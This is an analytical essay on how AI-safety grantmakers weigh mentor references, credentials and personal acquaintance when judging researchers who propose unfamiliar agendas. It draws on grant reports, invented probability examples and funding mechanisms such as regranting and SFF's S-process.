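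Azoulay and colleagues followed the fields of 452 such scientists. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published fewer papers in the field, but other people published more. Non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6% on average in the working-paper version of *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. Many of the additional papers came from people new to the field. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

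Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a field's leader while that leader is alive. The same could happen in alignment. Someone with an unfamiliar approach to interpretability might not apply for a grant if she expects a well-known interpretability researcher to advise the fund.

But the study doesn't show that the leaders had been refusing to support outsiders. The working paper mentions intellectual, social and resource barriers to entry, and only some of these involve endorsement. An outsider might have stayed away because they thought a brilliant scientist was already answering the important questions. The changes were also modest. Azoulay himself said, "It's not a revolution," and the affected fields grew by about 7% overall, according to an American Economic Association summary of the study.

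Alignment is also younger than most of these fields and has many possible endorsers, including more than 100 MATS mentors. The comparison fits better in a small area such as agent foundations, where only a few established researchers could assess a new mathematical proposal and one unfavourable opinion might matter a lot.

### Funders who cannot assess an unfamiliar idea

The last step in the argument is that funders had little time to assess research agendas themselves. An LTFF manager had only a few hours for each application, and Open Philanthropy was not much better placed. One of its grantmakers wrote in the 2023 question session hosted by Zhang that only one person there worked full-time on grants for technical AI safety. That person could not have followed every research agenda closely enough to judge a departure from it.

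In the funders' review, plex complains that Open Philanthropy was "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness", such as credentials, which an outsider can check without understanding the research. plex thought this led Open Philanthropy to miss strange but potentially very valuable projects, and to spend too much on academics whose work wouldn't help with systems far more capable than people. The main recommendation was to hire some of the few people who can judge conceptual research on its technical merit.

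plex, who made this criticism, reports having helped to raise about $2 million for various organisations and having skimmed about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants. plex also praised Open Philanthropy's transparency and some of its career grants. But the review doesn't include a count of the unfamiliar projects Open Philanthropy rejected, or evidence that any of them would have succeeded. plex disclosed having helped projects that received money from some of the funders under review.

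The discussion with Open Philanthropy continued in a call, which plex described as productive. plex expected to speak to another of its grantmakers and planned to write up the main disagreements afterwards. In the 2023 session, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, speaking personally, had already offered a partial defence. She warned people not to conclude that a project was a poor use of money just because Open Philanthropy hadn't funded it, since many of its grantmakers were extremely short of time. This explains some missed projects without assuming that grantmakers overvalue credentials, but being short of time also gives them more reason to rely on credentials.

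plex made a related complaint about Manifund, arguing that it chose some regrantors for their high profile instead of their understanding of the risks. Someone from Manifund disagreed about which regrantors had good judgement and suggested evaluating them by the grants they had made. That seems fair, but it takes time, and some regrantors had made only one grant or none.

These complaints support a broader claim than the one about mentors. A degree from a famous university is easy for funders to recognise, and an originator can have one without knowing anybody in alignment. If a funder relies mostly on credentials, an originator with a strong doctorate may do well, and somebody without one may do badly even if a mentor admires her.

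Funders also probably can't avoid relying on other people altogether. One of plex's suggestions for how the Survival and Flourishing Fund could support more individuals was to use existing opinions from people its evaluators somewhat trust. The evaluators would otherwise have to do a lot of technical reading for dozens of additional applications. This might work well for researchers whose work someone in the network has read, but the originator of a new agenda would gain little from it if nobody had read their work.

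Another exchange in Zhang's session shows how hard it can be for a grantmaker to judge research progress. Someone asked whether the LTFF had rejected any promising proposals in metaphilosophy, which studies how philosophy works and what counts as progress in it. The manager who answered found the subject interesting but didn't know how anyone could tell whether a person was making substantive progress. The questioner replied that a grantmaker could use her own philosophical judgement, defer to other people's, or do both, and that nobody had a more objective method.

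That manager couldn't remember seeing an application on the subject. The closest were a few on unusual uses of decision theory. If this is typical, some unfamiliar directions go unfunded because nobody applies for money to work on them, and changing how funders treat references would not directly help.

Grantmakers can also treat the existence of other projects as a kind of endorsement. When someone asked in the same session how the fund viewed applications that would compete with existing work, the reply was encouraging, partly because an existing project usually means the niche is worth working on. This reasoning is sensible for judging a second project in an area, but it also means that a proposal in an empty niche has one fewer point in its favour.

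However, the LTFF's managers did ignore endorsements when the research didn't convince them. They seem to have trusted other people's judgment more on applicants than on projects, so the argument is weaker when the originator of a new agenda can easily demonstrate their abilities.

### What silence means for an originator

A missing reference can still hurt an originator if a manager reads too much into it. In the earlier example, an applicant's chance of doing good work falls from 20% to about 9% when she has a mentor who could have endorsed her and didn't. A missing endorsement means much less if she never had a mentor.

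Suppose, again using invented figures, that 20 out of 100 originators would do good work, the same share as among applicants with mentors. Originators have trouble finding endorsers, and only 20% of the good ones and 10% of the weak ones succeed.

- Four good originators (20% of 20) and eight weak ones (10% of 80) find an endorser.
- That leaves 16 good originators and 72 weak ones without an endorsement, or 88 people in all.
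- Of those 88 people, 16 are good, so the lack of an endorsement lowers an originator's chance from 20% to about 18%.

A missing endorsement has a likelihood ratio of about 0.89 for the originator, against 0.375 for applicants with mentors. A manager who puts the originator's chance at 9% halves it without good reason.

The mistake would be hard to notice from experience. Suppose 90 of every 100 applicants have mentors and ten are originators. About 10% of unendorsed applicants would do good work, because most unendorsed applicants have mentors who declined to endorse them. A manager who kept careful records would find that 9% was nearly right for unendorsed applicants as a group. She would discover that originators differed only if she recorded them separately.

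If an originator does get an endorsement, it is weaker evidence in this example than one from a regular mentor. It raises her chance to 33%, compared with 47% for the applicant with a mentor, because finding an endorser depends partly on whom she happens to know.

The lack of an endorsement should count heavily against an originator only if she has shown her proposal to several researchers who understood it, say, five, and all of them thought it was wrong. She has then had her chance at an endorsement, much like a fellow with a mentor. So a manager should ask an applicant without references whether anyone qualified has read the work and what they thought of it, though often nobody will have replied to the applicant.

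Even if the manager corrects this mistake, the originator may not get a grant. If the fund can afford only projects with at least a 25% chance of success, 18% is still too low, and the fund would reject all 88 unendorsed originators, including the 16 who would have done good work. It would fund 14 of the 20 good applicants with mentors. A good applicant with a mentor would be three and a half times as likely to get a grant as an equally good originator, even though the manager had calculated every chance correctly.

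### Whether lower odds are deserved

Most new research directions probably fail, and an experienced researcher may have avoided a question because she could see that it would produce nothing useful. If so, it is too generous to assume that originators succeed as often as other applicants. The table shows the results if only 10% of originators would do good work.

| Invented group | Starting chance | Chance if endorsed | Chance if not |
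|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a mentor | 20% | 47% | 9% |
| Originators who succeed as often | 20% | 33% | 18% |
| Originators who succeed half as often | 10% | 18% | 9% |

In the last row, an originator without an endorsement has a 9% chance, the same as an applicant whose mentor declined to endorse her. A manager would be right to treat the two alike, but only by coincidence. The originator's chance is low because her direction is risky, and the lack of an endorsement has hardly changed it. Calling a referee is therefore unlikely to help her much, but a small first result showing that the idea can work might help a lot.

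Some evidence suggests that evaluators can judge the quality of a proposal by more than the applicant's reputation. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants and found that those with better review scores tended to produce better results, even after accounting for the researcher's track record. Low scores for novel proposals may therefore reflect real weaknesses. But the study covered only funded grants, and scores could be useful on average while still being too low for the most unusual proposals.

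The papers newcomers published after leading scientists died were unusually likely to become highly cited, which suggests that the newcomers' different ideas were not mostly bad. But this evidence covers only published papers, and the failures may never have been published.

An applicant with a low chance of success can be worth funding. If an endorsed applicant has a 47% chance and an originator has a 9% chance, the originator is still the better choice if her success would be worth more than about five times as much. If her chance is really 18%, her success needs to be worth only about two and a half times as much.

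For some projects, it is plausible that funding an unfamiliar idea adds more than funding further work on a known agenda. When several fellows are already extending an agenda, another may produce results that somebody else would have found a few months later. If the originator of a new idea doesn't pursue it, perhaps nobody will for years. But originators will be tempted to make this argument about any idea, and a grantmaker who accepts it without looking at the research can justify funding almost anything.

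The LTFF said that it tried to fund "weird things", and at least one comparison among its fictional applications suggests that it meant this. In *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like*, a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning asks for $120,000 to develop a novel approach to interpretability. That application would have cleared the fund's August 2023 bar of 2.9. A recent master's graduate who planned to work with a senior researcher on safety evaluations ranked lower, and would have been funded only at a bar of 2.5.

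The doctorate probably helped, and interpretability was already a popular area. The application may therefore resemble the moderately novel proposals that did well in the medical school's experiment. The list doesn't include a project that no fund manager knew how to classify, which would be a closer match for an unfamiliar agenda. The nearest is an $85,000 request to move into agent foundations, which would have needed the bar of 2.0 to be funded. But that applicant had already received a grant to learn about AI safety and had produced no substantial results, which is a good reason for a low score.

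### Records that could settle the question

Funders could test the argument with information that mostly passes through their hands already. For each application, they would need to record:

- whether the project extends an existing agenda, as judged by somebody who doesn't know the funding decision
- whether the applicant named a referee, whether the fund contacted that person, and whether the referee works on the same agenda
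- each manager's score before and after hearing from the referee
- the decision, and a later judgement of the research by people with no stake in the agenda

A fund could measure how much references matter by scoring each application before and after the reference call. If the calls raised scores by half a point on average for projects that extend known agendas and left scores for unfamiliar ones unchanged, the advantage would be half a point. The fund could then work out how many decisions would have gone the other way without the calls.

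Comparing acceptance rates is easier but less informative. Suppose a fund accepts 30% of applications that extend a known agenda and 20% of those that propose an unfamiliar one. It would need roughly 290 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance. If one in ten of the LTFF's 878 applications a year had proposed an unfamiliar agenda, the fund would have needed more than three years of records. Several funds could reach that number sooner by pooling their records, as long as they counted each applicant only once.

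Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the fund was making a mistake, because the unfamiliar projects might have been worse. The results of grants that were only just approved would be more revealing. If managers apply the same standard to everyone, originators who narrowly got a grant should do about as well as other applicants who narrowly got one. If the originators regularly do better, the managers have been holding them to a higher standard.

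That test depends on a fair measure of success. Citations would favour known agendas, since more people work on them and have reason to cite each other. A panel of existing mentors could share the original referees' blind spots. A funder might do better to ask researchers from several competing agendas to assess the work without knowing who endorsed it.

A fund also needs to know how good the projects it rejected were. Li measured the quality of unsuccessful NIH applications by searching for later papers by the same person on the same subject. She could do this because NIH applicants often propose research that is nearly finished. Independent alignment researchers are more likely to apply at the start of a project, and someone who gets no grant may take a job and abandon the project. If she publishes nothing afterwards, the fund can't tell whether the project would have been good.

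Some researchers with unfamiliar agendas will never appear in the records because they don't apply. Love reports in *When the Experts Are Biased* that Li worries researchers who expect a biased decision will put less effort into their research and applications. A funder could roughly estimate how many people this affects by asking participants in courses and conferences whether they considered applying and, if they didn't apply, why not.

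The quarterly reports that EA Funds has promised for the Transformative AI Fund would cover part of this. They would be much more useful with a table showing how many familiar and unfamiliar projects the fund rejected, and how many of each had a reference. The table needn't identify anyone, though a fund with only two or three originators in a quarter should probably publish it once a year. Managers would have to record their scores before and after each call, starting with the first application, because those scores can't be recovered later.

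## What originators have shown in place of a mentor's reference

No alignment fund has published records like these, so the best evidence about originators comes from grants that the LTFF explained publicly. Its reports from 2019 to 2021 are especially useful because managers often wrote several paragraphs about one grant and admitted what they hadn't understood. The reports discuss Vanessa Kosoy, John Wentworth and Alex Turner, who were all pursuing their own ideas. All three had people to vouch for them, but as far as the reports show, the praise came from researchers who had read or discussed their work, not from a mentor who had set it.

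### Kosoy, Wentworth and Turner

Kosoy received $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in November 2020. Her "learning-theoretic" agenda uses the mathematics of how agents learn from experience to work out what an aligned AI system would have to be like. She had already published dozens of posts and hundreds of comments on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss work in progress. Habryka wrote in the fund's *November 2020* report (2020) that he didn't fully understand her agenda and had relied mainly on references. These came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for work on agent foundations, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and from a few independent researchers.

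Nearly all the referees thought Kosoy's direction was worth pursuing and that she should get the money, though not all of them thought it was the most promising in the field. It is easier for an originator to pass this test than to be ranked first, because a referee can think an idea is worth a year of someone's work and still prefer his own. Habryka also had some first-hand evidence, since he had benefited from two strands of her earlier research and admired her critiques of other people's work. He was more excited about this grant than any other in the round.

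Habryka still relied on references when the fund supported Kosoy again, so her public work had earned her plenty of referees but had not made her agenda easy for him to judge.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth (2021) recalls leaving his job as a data scientist in late 2018 and trying several things before settling on alignment. A year later the LTFF gave him $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction, which concerns how a short summary can capture what matters about a complicated system. Habryka (2019) reported that Wentworth had attended a summer programme at MIRI, where researchers were excited by the directions he proposed, and that several alignment researchers had given strong testimonials. Wentworth had also been posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, where top researchers had given substantive replies, and Habryka named this as one of the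 main reasons for the grant.

In the spring of 2021 Wentworth received another $35,000 to test what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many human concepts reflect real patterns in the world, so a trained AI system would probably learn similar ones. If that is right, it might be easier to get a system to understand what people want. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* report (2021), four of the six managers gave the application the highest possible score, one gave it a lower score, and one didn't score it.

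Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project very exciting, but he would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had done good work should get "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow ideas others don't find exciting. He also said that he and two other researchers were very positive about Wentworth's work. Because Hubinger's own judgement, Wentworth's track record and the other researchers' praise all favoured the grant, we can't tell how much the praise mattered. This kind of tenure also doesn't help first-time applicants.

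Wentworth explained the work on the AXRP podcast, in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). The episode is a slightly weaker sign of outside interest than it looks, because the LTFF had paid $5,280 towards the podcast in the same round as his second grant. His later role is more meaningful: little more than three years after his first grant, he was a MATS mentor and was giving references himself, including the one for Kaarel Hänni's team. *Some advice on independent research* uses him as an example of someone whose agenda no institution was pursuing, and recommends that such people eventually become mentors. We can't tell from his influence whether the hypothesis is true.

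Turner's first grant depended most clearly on other people's opinion of the project. He was a third-year PhD student, so not fully independent, and wanted to spend less time teaching and more on alignment. He had designed a way to limit an AI system's side effects, roughly by discouraging the system from changing how well it could achieve other goals. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report (2019), Habryka explained why he recommended $30,000 even though he thought research of this kind was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems.

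Habryka liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum's sister site, and had started on unsolved problems long before he finished studying. He asked for criticism early, and his method had recently led to a collaboration with DeepMind's safety team. But Habryka wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended the grant, or would have recommended less money, if researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the research. He had doubts about it, but wasn't spending enough time on the field to give them much weight. So a manager who is sceptical of a project can still recommend it if he also doubts his own judgement and likes how the applicant works.

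The fund gave Turner another $30,000 in both 2020 and 2021. By the second grant, Habryka had become more open to the approach, partly because of what Turner had produced. He also argued that promising work that many people doubt is often more valuable than work already known to be good, because others are less likely to do it. He investigated little further for the third grant, although he had received more references.

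### Applicants without a reference

After the Long-Term Future Fund announced its August 2019 grants, a reader asked why most of the independent AI safety researchers it funded seemed to have little or no online presence. The reader would have preferred grants to people who wrote interesting posts and comments, and named five, including Wentworth, who got his first grant that November.

Another of the five replied that the fund had already declined them once. They had no references because they didn't know many people in the field. But they had also published nothing yet, and they called the application "fairly low-effort" because they didn't need the money at the time. They had told the fund so. Any of this could explain the rejection. By the time of the discussion, they had been posting for about two months and were preparing a serious application, but they still hadn't had enough contact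 with any senior researcher to ask for a reference. They suspected that people who post their ideas online are slightly more isolated than average, because others can get feedback from colleagues.

The fund answered that active online contributors were exactly the sort of applicant it wanted, but few applied. Some of its grantees had come through the networking of Alex Zhu, who was then a manager. In April 2019 Zhu had recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers working on foundational questions. He found their research promising and said he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with any of them. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company with one of them, and a MIRI researcher had recommended another. Zhu planned to have MIRI researchers assess the results. These three didn't need a mentor's reference because the manager already knew them, an advantage Rebecca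 Kagan later complained about.

Steve Byrnes, also on the reader's list, described his path in a reply to Wentworth's guide. He took up alignment in 2019 as a hobby, alongside a full-time job and children. His first original ideas were bad. He then had different ones and blogged about them for about a year before applying to the LTFF, which rejected him but told him what was missing. He found the advice hard to follow in the little time he had. Meanwhile, his rejected application reached other funders, and one offered him a grant a few months later.

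Marc-Everin Carauleanu comes closest in these reports to being an originator without a sponsor. Hubinger wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's 2021 report that Carauleanu was "pretty unknown to all of us" and had little track record in AI safety. Carauleanu asked for $2,491 to write about how evolution led people to care about others for their own sake. Hubinger thought this was a very exciting question and that choosing it showed good research taste. He talked with Carauleanu, and already had some experience with the person Carauleanu would be working with. Hubinger also set a lower bar because the sum was small, though he said this wasn't a large factor.

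In the same round, the fund gave $80,000 to Logan Strohl, who was developing a method for investigating questions that don't yet have a settled theory. Habryka thought the project would quite probably produce little of value. But Strohl had many highly positive references, and Habryka had been impressed when working with Strohl. The fund risked about 32 times as much on an unusual idea from someone it knew as it gave Carauleanu, who hadn't asked for more.

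### Whether independent researchers need mentors

A mentor might also be necessary for doing the research well, whoever pays for it. Managers of the Long-Term Future Fund and readers debated this in the fund's 2020 question session. One reader pointed out that entry-level jobs in AI safety were so competitive that missing out on one was weak evidence about a person's ability. Bergal agreed, and gave this as a reason to fund independent work. Gleave largely agreed. He was happy to support people temporarily, until an organisation would hire them, but he was reluctant to see a large share of the field working alone for years, because organisations offer structure and mentorship. He would rather help organisations grow faster.

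Someone answered that the founders of the first AI safety organisations were already a "proof of concept", since they had no mentors in AI safety and less support than independent researchers had in 2020. On this view, an organisation is just a group of independent researchers whose collaboration has become stable.

The historical claim is almost bound to be true, since the first people in a field can't have had mentors in it. It shows that people can succeed without a mentor, but not how often, because nobody counted those who tried at the same time and failed. The founders may also have had good teachers in other subjects, patient donors, or each other. Still, an originator is in much the same position as the founders were. Nobody knows more about her question than she does, so a mentor can't tell her what to try next, though he can point out a gap in a proof.

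Gleave treated mentorship as one consideration among several. In 2021 he recommended $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year trying to define what it means for a system to have goals. Gleave said he set a fairly high bar for long periods of independent research. It helped that Shimi had a PhD, that Hubinger was informally mentoring him for about an hour a week, and that Shimi wanted to join an organisation but was struggling to find a place during the pandemic.

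Daniel Eth, a guest manager, listed the dangers of working alone when he supported Tegan McCaslin's third grant for independent research on AI forecasting. A researcher can drift away from what the field needs to know. She may get too little feedback to notice mistakes or improve her skills, and her work will have fewer readers than it deserves. Eth mainly suggested sharing unfinished work more widely. If he is right, much of what an originator needs from a mentor is regular criticism, which several readers who disagree with her could provide.

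### Richard Ngo's donations

In 2020 the LTFF gave Richard Ngo up to $150,000 for a PhD at Cambridge on how far the development of human intelligence is a guide to that of advanced AI. Bergal explained the grant mainly by citing his writing, especially a report on why advanced AI might be dangerous, which she called the best statement of that case she knew of. She didn't mention a reference, though Ngo also had a master's degree from Cambridge and had worked as a research engineer at DeepMind.

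Five years later, Ngo's *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025) listed about $460,000 in donations. He had sold some of his OpenAI shares, and $360,000 of the total was his own money. The other $100,000 came from a Manifund regranting budget.

| Recipient | Amount | Ngo's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone | $100,000 | Respect for Habryka's thinking and judgement |
| Apart Research | $100,000 | Hackathons that let people try AI safety research |
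| Sahil, for work on "live theory" | $100,000 | Fruitful conversations and an ambitious, coherent vision |
| Alignment of Complex Systems research group | $50,000 | Respect for Jan Kulveit's philosophical and technical thinking |
| Janus | $50,000 | Experiments that might lead to new paradigms for understanding AI |
| *Inference Magazine* | About $25,000 | A public debate on whether AI progress could become explosive |
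| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | $20,000 | Conferences on agent foundations |
| *Palladium* | $15,000 | Good thinking about politics on a small budget |

Less than half of this money went toward a search for new paradigms. Ngo described the donations to Sahil, Janus and Kulveit's group, $200,000 in all, as bets on his own research taste. He had made two other donations because he thought the AI safety community as a whole should fund such things, and he was less happy with those. Looking back, he would have given Apart Research perhaps half as much and the debate nothing.

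Personal acquaintance almost entirely took the place of a reference here. Ngo said that Sahil, Janus and the research group included some of the people with whom he had his most productive research discussions. He was unsure whether Sahil's plans would achieve the vision behind them, and he disagreed with parts of that vision, but the conversations had convinced him it was worth a bet. A funder who has argued with someone for hours doesn't have to rely on a referee who might exaggerate, but he may still overrate people who think as he does or who are good at talking.

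A stranger with an equally good idea would first have to get into one of those conversations. Ngo's reply to a reader suggests this could be difficult for a newcomer, since he believes the best thinkers in the field are still disproportionately those who joined very early. He admitted that he had once needed a lot of reassurance before getting involved.

Ngo may also fund fewer originators in future. He had decided that the best way to bet on his research taste was to hire assistants for his own research, and he expected this to use most of his next year's donation budget if it went well. He encouraged others who had made money at AI companies to do the same. This may well produce original research, but it will be based on the donors' own ideas.

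### What the substitutes cost

Wentworth's guide to independent research includes a rough model, which he got from Habryka, of how people won alignment grants from the LTFF. An applicant usually needed a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted, or else an application or public work that showed a real understanding of the problem. Applications that did this were rare, so Wentworth told newcomers to expect to rely on public writing. Habryka wrote that he probably wouldn't have recommended a 2019 grant to David Manheim without Manheim's record of open discussion, because he wasn't excited about the project.

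Writing of this kind takes a lot of time. Wentworth could finish a grant application in about a day because he had already explained his strategy, with examples, in many posts. Posts can also go unread. He warned that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising, and suggested asking them for feedback directly. In a comment on the guide, an independent researcher aged 50 cautioned newcomers that they could see the forum about equally well as a big tent for every new idea or as a social media hang-out. Public criticism can also wear people down. One researcher who had proposed a new theory of how learning systems form values wrote that they had burned out and no longer wanted to post, partly because readers kept saying they already knew it all.

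**A finished result** is better evidence, because a manager can check it without trusting anybody. But the applicant must do some of the research before anyone pays for it. Turner could design his method while a university supported him. Someone whose idea requires training a model may not be able to produce even a first result without money for computing.

**A funder who can judge the work** may spare the applicant much of this, as Hubinger did for Carauleanu. But the applicant may not know which grantmakers can understand her idea, and at the LTFF she couldn't choose who investigated it. An applicant who finds the right funder still depends on that person's taste, and may have to start again if the funder leaves or changes plans.

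**A small first grant** requires less from the funder. But $2,491 lasts about three and a half weeks for someone who lives on $3,000 a month, and few people would leave a job for that. It suits a student, or a question that someone can answer in the evenings. The applicant then has to apply again, and the decision can take longer than the period the grant paid for.

**Savings or a job** can pay for all the others. Wentworth went about a year between leaving his job and getting his first grant. At $2,500 a month, a year like that costs $30,000, as much as the grant itself. Needing such savings shuts out people with debts or relatives to support, however good their ideas are. Byrnes avoided the risk of living on savings by keeping his job, but he had to fit his research and writing around it.

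Nearly everyone in these cases eventually got funding, so the cases are a poor guide to an originator's chances. In a made-up example, 50 originators each spend a year posting their ideas in public. Funders fund five of them, and the other 45 go back to ordinary jobs. The grant reports would cover only the five, all of whom wrote in public, so writing would look like a reliable route to funding even though it worked for only one in ten.

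The 45 may have had worse ideas or run out of savings sooner. We can't tell from grant reports, because none of the 45 would appear in them. We know about the applicant without references only because a stranger happened to praise their posts and the applicant wrote back.

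## Funding methods that rely less on a mentor's word

Suppose three fund managers score two proposals on the LTFF's scale. A proposal for an unfamiliar idea gets a 5 and two 1s, so it averages 2.3 and falls below a funding threshold of 2.5. A proposal that extends a known agenda gets three 3s and passes, although no manager rated it highly.

If each manager controls a third of the money, the one who gave the 5 can fund the unfamiliar proposal without persuading the other two, so she doesn't need a reference to show them. But a lone 5 may mean either that only she understood the idea or that only she missed what was wrong with it.

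### Regrantors who decide alone

For its 2025 programme, Manifund (2025) gave each regrantor a budget of at least $100,000, mainly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and let them decide alone what to fund. The money can reach a researcher's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. Manifund publishes the regrantor's name and reasons so others can judge the decision.

Between April 2025 and June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants worth $2.0 million, an average of just under $14,000, according to Manifund. The eight best-funded projects received about $1.1 million, and all eight appear to be organisations, teams or group programmes. Manifund doesn't count individuals separately, but they must have received less than half of the money. Individuals got smaller sums, such as the $32,000 Joel Becker gave to someone moving into AI safety research and software engineering.

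Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person notices a few opportunities that others miss. One example is Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness who wasn't sure whether to ask anyone to fund his research. In October 2023 Becker gave him $7,200, which let him do five weeks of research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. Joseph Bloom, who also had support from the LTFF, received $25,000 for six months of independent research and now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

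Manifund chose these cases to raise money, so they don't show how a typical grant turns out. Its boldest claim is about Timaeus, a research group that received $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which won a $160 million grant. Manifund calculates that its early contribution, if treated like a stake in a company, would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all the money it has regranted so far. But this calculation measures success by a later funder's decision. Early money can attract later money without improving the research, as the study of Dutch scientists suggests.

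The main objection to regranting is that regrantors fund people they know. Manifund itself counts personal contacts among regrantors' advantages, and some regrantors have funded projects they were very close to. For example, Neel Nanda gave $19,000 to a project called "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which apparently came from his own group of MATS fellows. If so, he was both the mentor endorsing the work and the regrantor deciding to fund it.

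Regrantors also draw on other people's opinions, though they are free to ignore them. Thomas Larsen gave $40,000 to a team studying how AI systems might deal with agents they can never contact. He wrote that he had asked several people he trusted and that all were positive about the team. When Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, he said that his colleagues had heavily influenced his view of it.

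Someone who knows a lot of researchers can find people whom larger funders miss. A commenter on *Alignment Fellowship*, a LessWrong post, recalls paying about $12,000 for what was probably a year of study by a mathematics PhD. The PhD later discovered "glitch tokens", fragments of text that make language models behave strangely. The commenter thinks that talented people who live cheaply "are not that rare if you hang out in the right places". This way of finding people favors those who are already in such places.

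A stranger can post a proposal on Manifund, but regrantors may never read it. In *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, plex complains that Manifund doesn't make this clear to applicants, and estimates by eye that about two-thirds of the open proposals had no funding. Manifund replied that its homepage gives a fair idea of what gets funded and its bar isn't very different from other funders', but agreed that regrantors were less active than it would like.

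Open calls are hard to win too. Manifund also houses grantmaking.ai, which received 581 applications for one round in 2026 and funded 33 of them, with an average grant of about $30,000.

Letting a single regrantor approve a grant also makes it easier for a harmful project to get money. Suppose each of 13 regrantors, the number in the 2025 programme, has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a given harmful project. The chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. If a majority had to agree, the chance would be close to zero. But an excellent project that only one expert in 20 would appreciate also has about a 49% chance with 13 separate budgets and almost no chance in a majority vote.

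Both figures are too high for real regrantors, who don't all read every proposal and who share many opinions. Still, the example suggests a compromise: a funder could let one regrantor approve a grant but give the others a few days to report a specific danger. They could not block the grant merely because they found the research unpromising.

Separate budgets help only if different people control them. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving handed its career programme over to BlueDot, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). An applicant rejected by BlueDot therefore has one fewer place to get a second opinion.

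### Curves for the value of each dollar

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn. It uses the S-process, short for "simulation process", in which evaluators called recommenders influence separate shares of the money.

Each recommender draws a curve for every application, showing how much good each further dollar would do. A project's first $50,000 might pay for its only researcher, while the next $50,000 pays for a less useful assistant. The software doesn't let the curves rise. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and can change their curves during the round. An algorithm then distributes money on behalf of each recommender in turn, following that person's curves (SFF, 2023).

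In this invented round, three recommenders each direct $50,000 of a $150,000 budget. The numbers show how much they value each dollar.

| Recommender | Unfamiliar project, first $50,000 | Familiar project, first $50,000 | Familiar project, second $50,000 | Familiar project, third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

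If the fund followed the averages, it would give all $150,000 to the familiar project, because even the third $50,000 for that project has a higher average (2.7) than the first $50,000 for the unfamiliar one (2.3). If the recommenders took turns, A would give $50,000 to the unfamiliar project, and B and C would each give $50,000 to the familiar one.

In practice, funders also draw curves, showing how much they want to defer to each recommender, and they can adjust the final amounts. SFF also directs some money by the average of everybody's curves, which it calls the "synthetic mean recommender". In the 2025 round this accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF (2025) recommended.

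That round had twelve recommenders, with six on the Main Track and three each on the specialised Freedom and Fairness tracks. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research projects, got $200,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the other tracks or the synthetic mean. Of the 88 recommendations on SFF's list, 30 came entirely from one track. We can't tell how many of these had only one supporter, since each track had at least three recommenders, but a rule based on the overall average would probably have rejected some of them.

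SFF's process has done less for individuals. Only three of the 88 recommendations named an individual researcher as the recipient, and together they came to $690,000, about 2% of the total.

| Recipient in 2025 | Main Track | Freedom Track | Fairness Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | $108,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $30,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | $80,000 | $110,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $230,000 |
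| James Payor | $105,000 | $34,000 | $0 | $63,000 | $202,000 |
| AI Safety Camp, for comparison | $0 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |

Each of the three researchers had support from two tracks and the synthetic mean, so none of them depended on a single enthusiast. They also received the money through charities. An older SFF page said its grants were for existing charities and referred people without an institutional affiliation to a sister programme.

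plex calls the S-process "more org-shaped". The application takes a lot of work for one person who needs a year's stipend. A $2 million organisation and a $50,000 researcher may take equally long to evaluate, so a busy recommender will reasonably start with the organisation. Someone familiar with the process replied that individuals could still get funded, and counted about four in a recent round.

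SFF has since grown, recommending $63.1 million in 115 grants in its main 2026 round, and Dustin Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a funder. In October 2026 SFF withdrew a recommendation for Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable, though he kept an earlier, faster grant. Because the funders have the final say, even a researcher with a strong reputation among recommenders can lose funding late in the process.

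### Speculation grants

Wentworth's faster grant was a "speculation grant", which SFF offers to people who can't wait for a round to finish. About 40 "speculators" can each approve such grants from their own budgets. The budgets average around $500,000 and total roughly $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. A speculator can decide within a week, though SFF doesn't promise an answer by any date.

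A speculator's budget grows or shrinks depending on how the next round's recommenders judge the speculator's grants. SFF (2025) gives the example of Alice, who has $200,000 and spends $50,000 of it on a grant. The recommenders later judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 would have done if every dollar did as much good as the best dollar in their round. If Tallinn's settlement budget is large enough to triple that figure, Alice gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for future grants.

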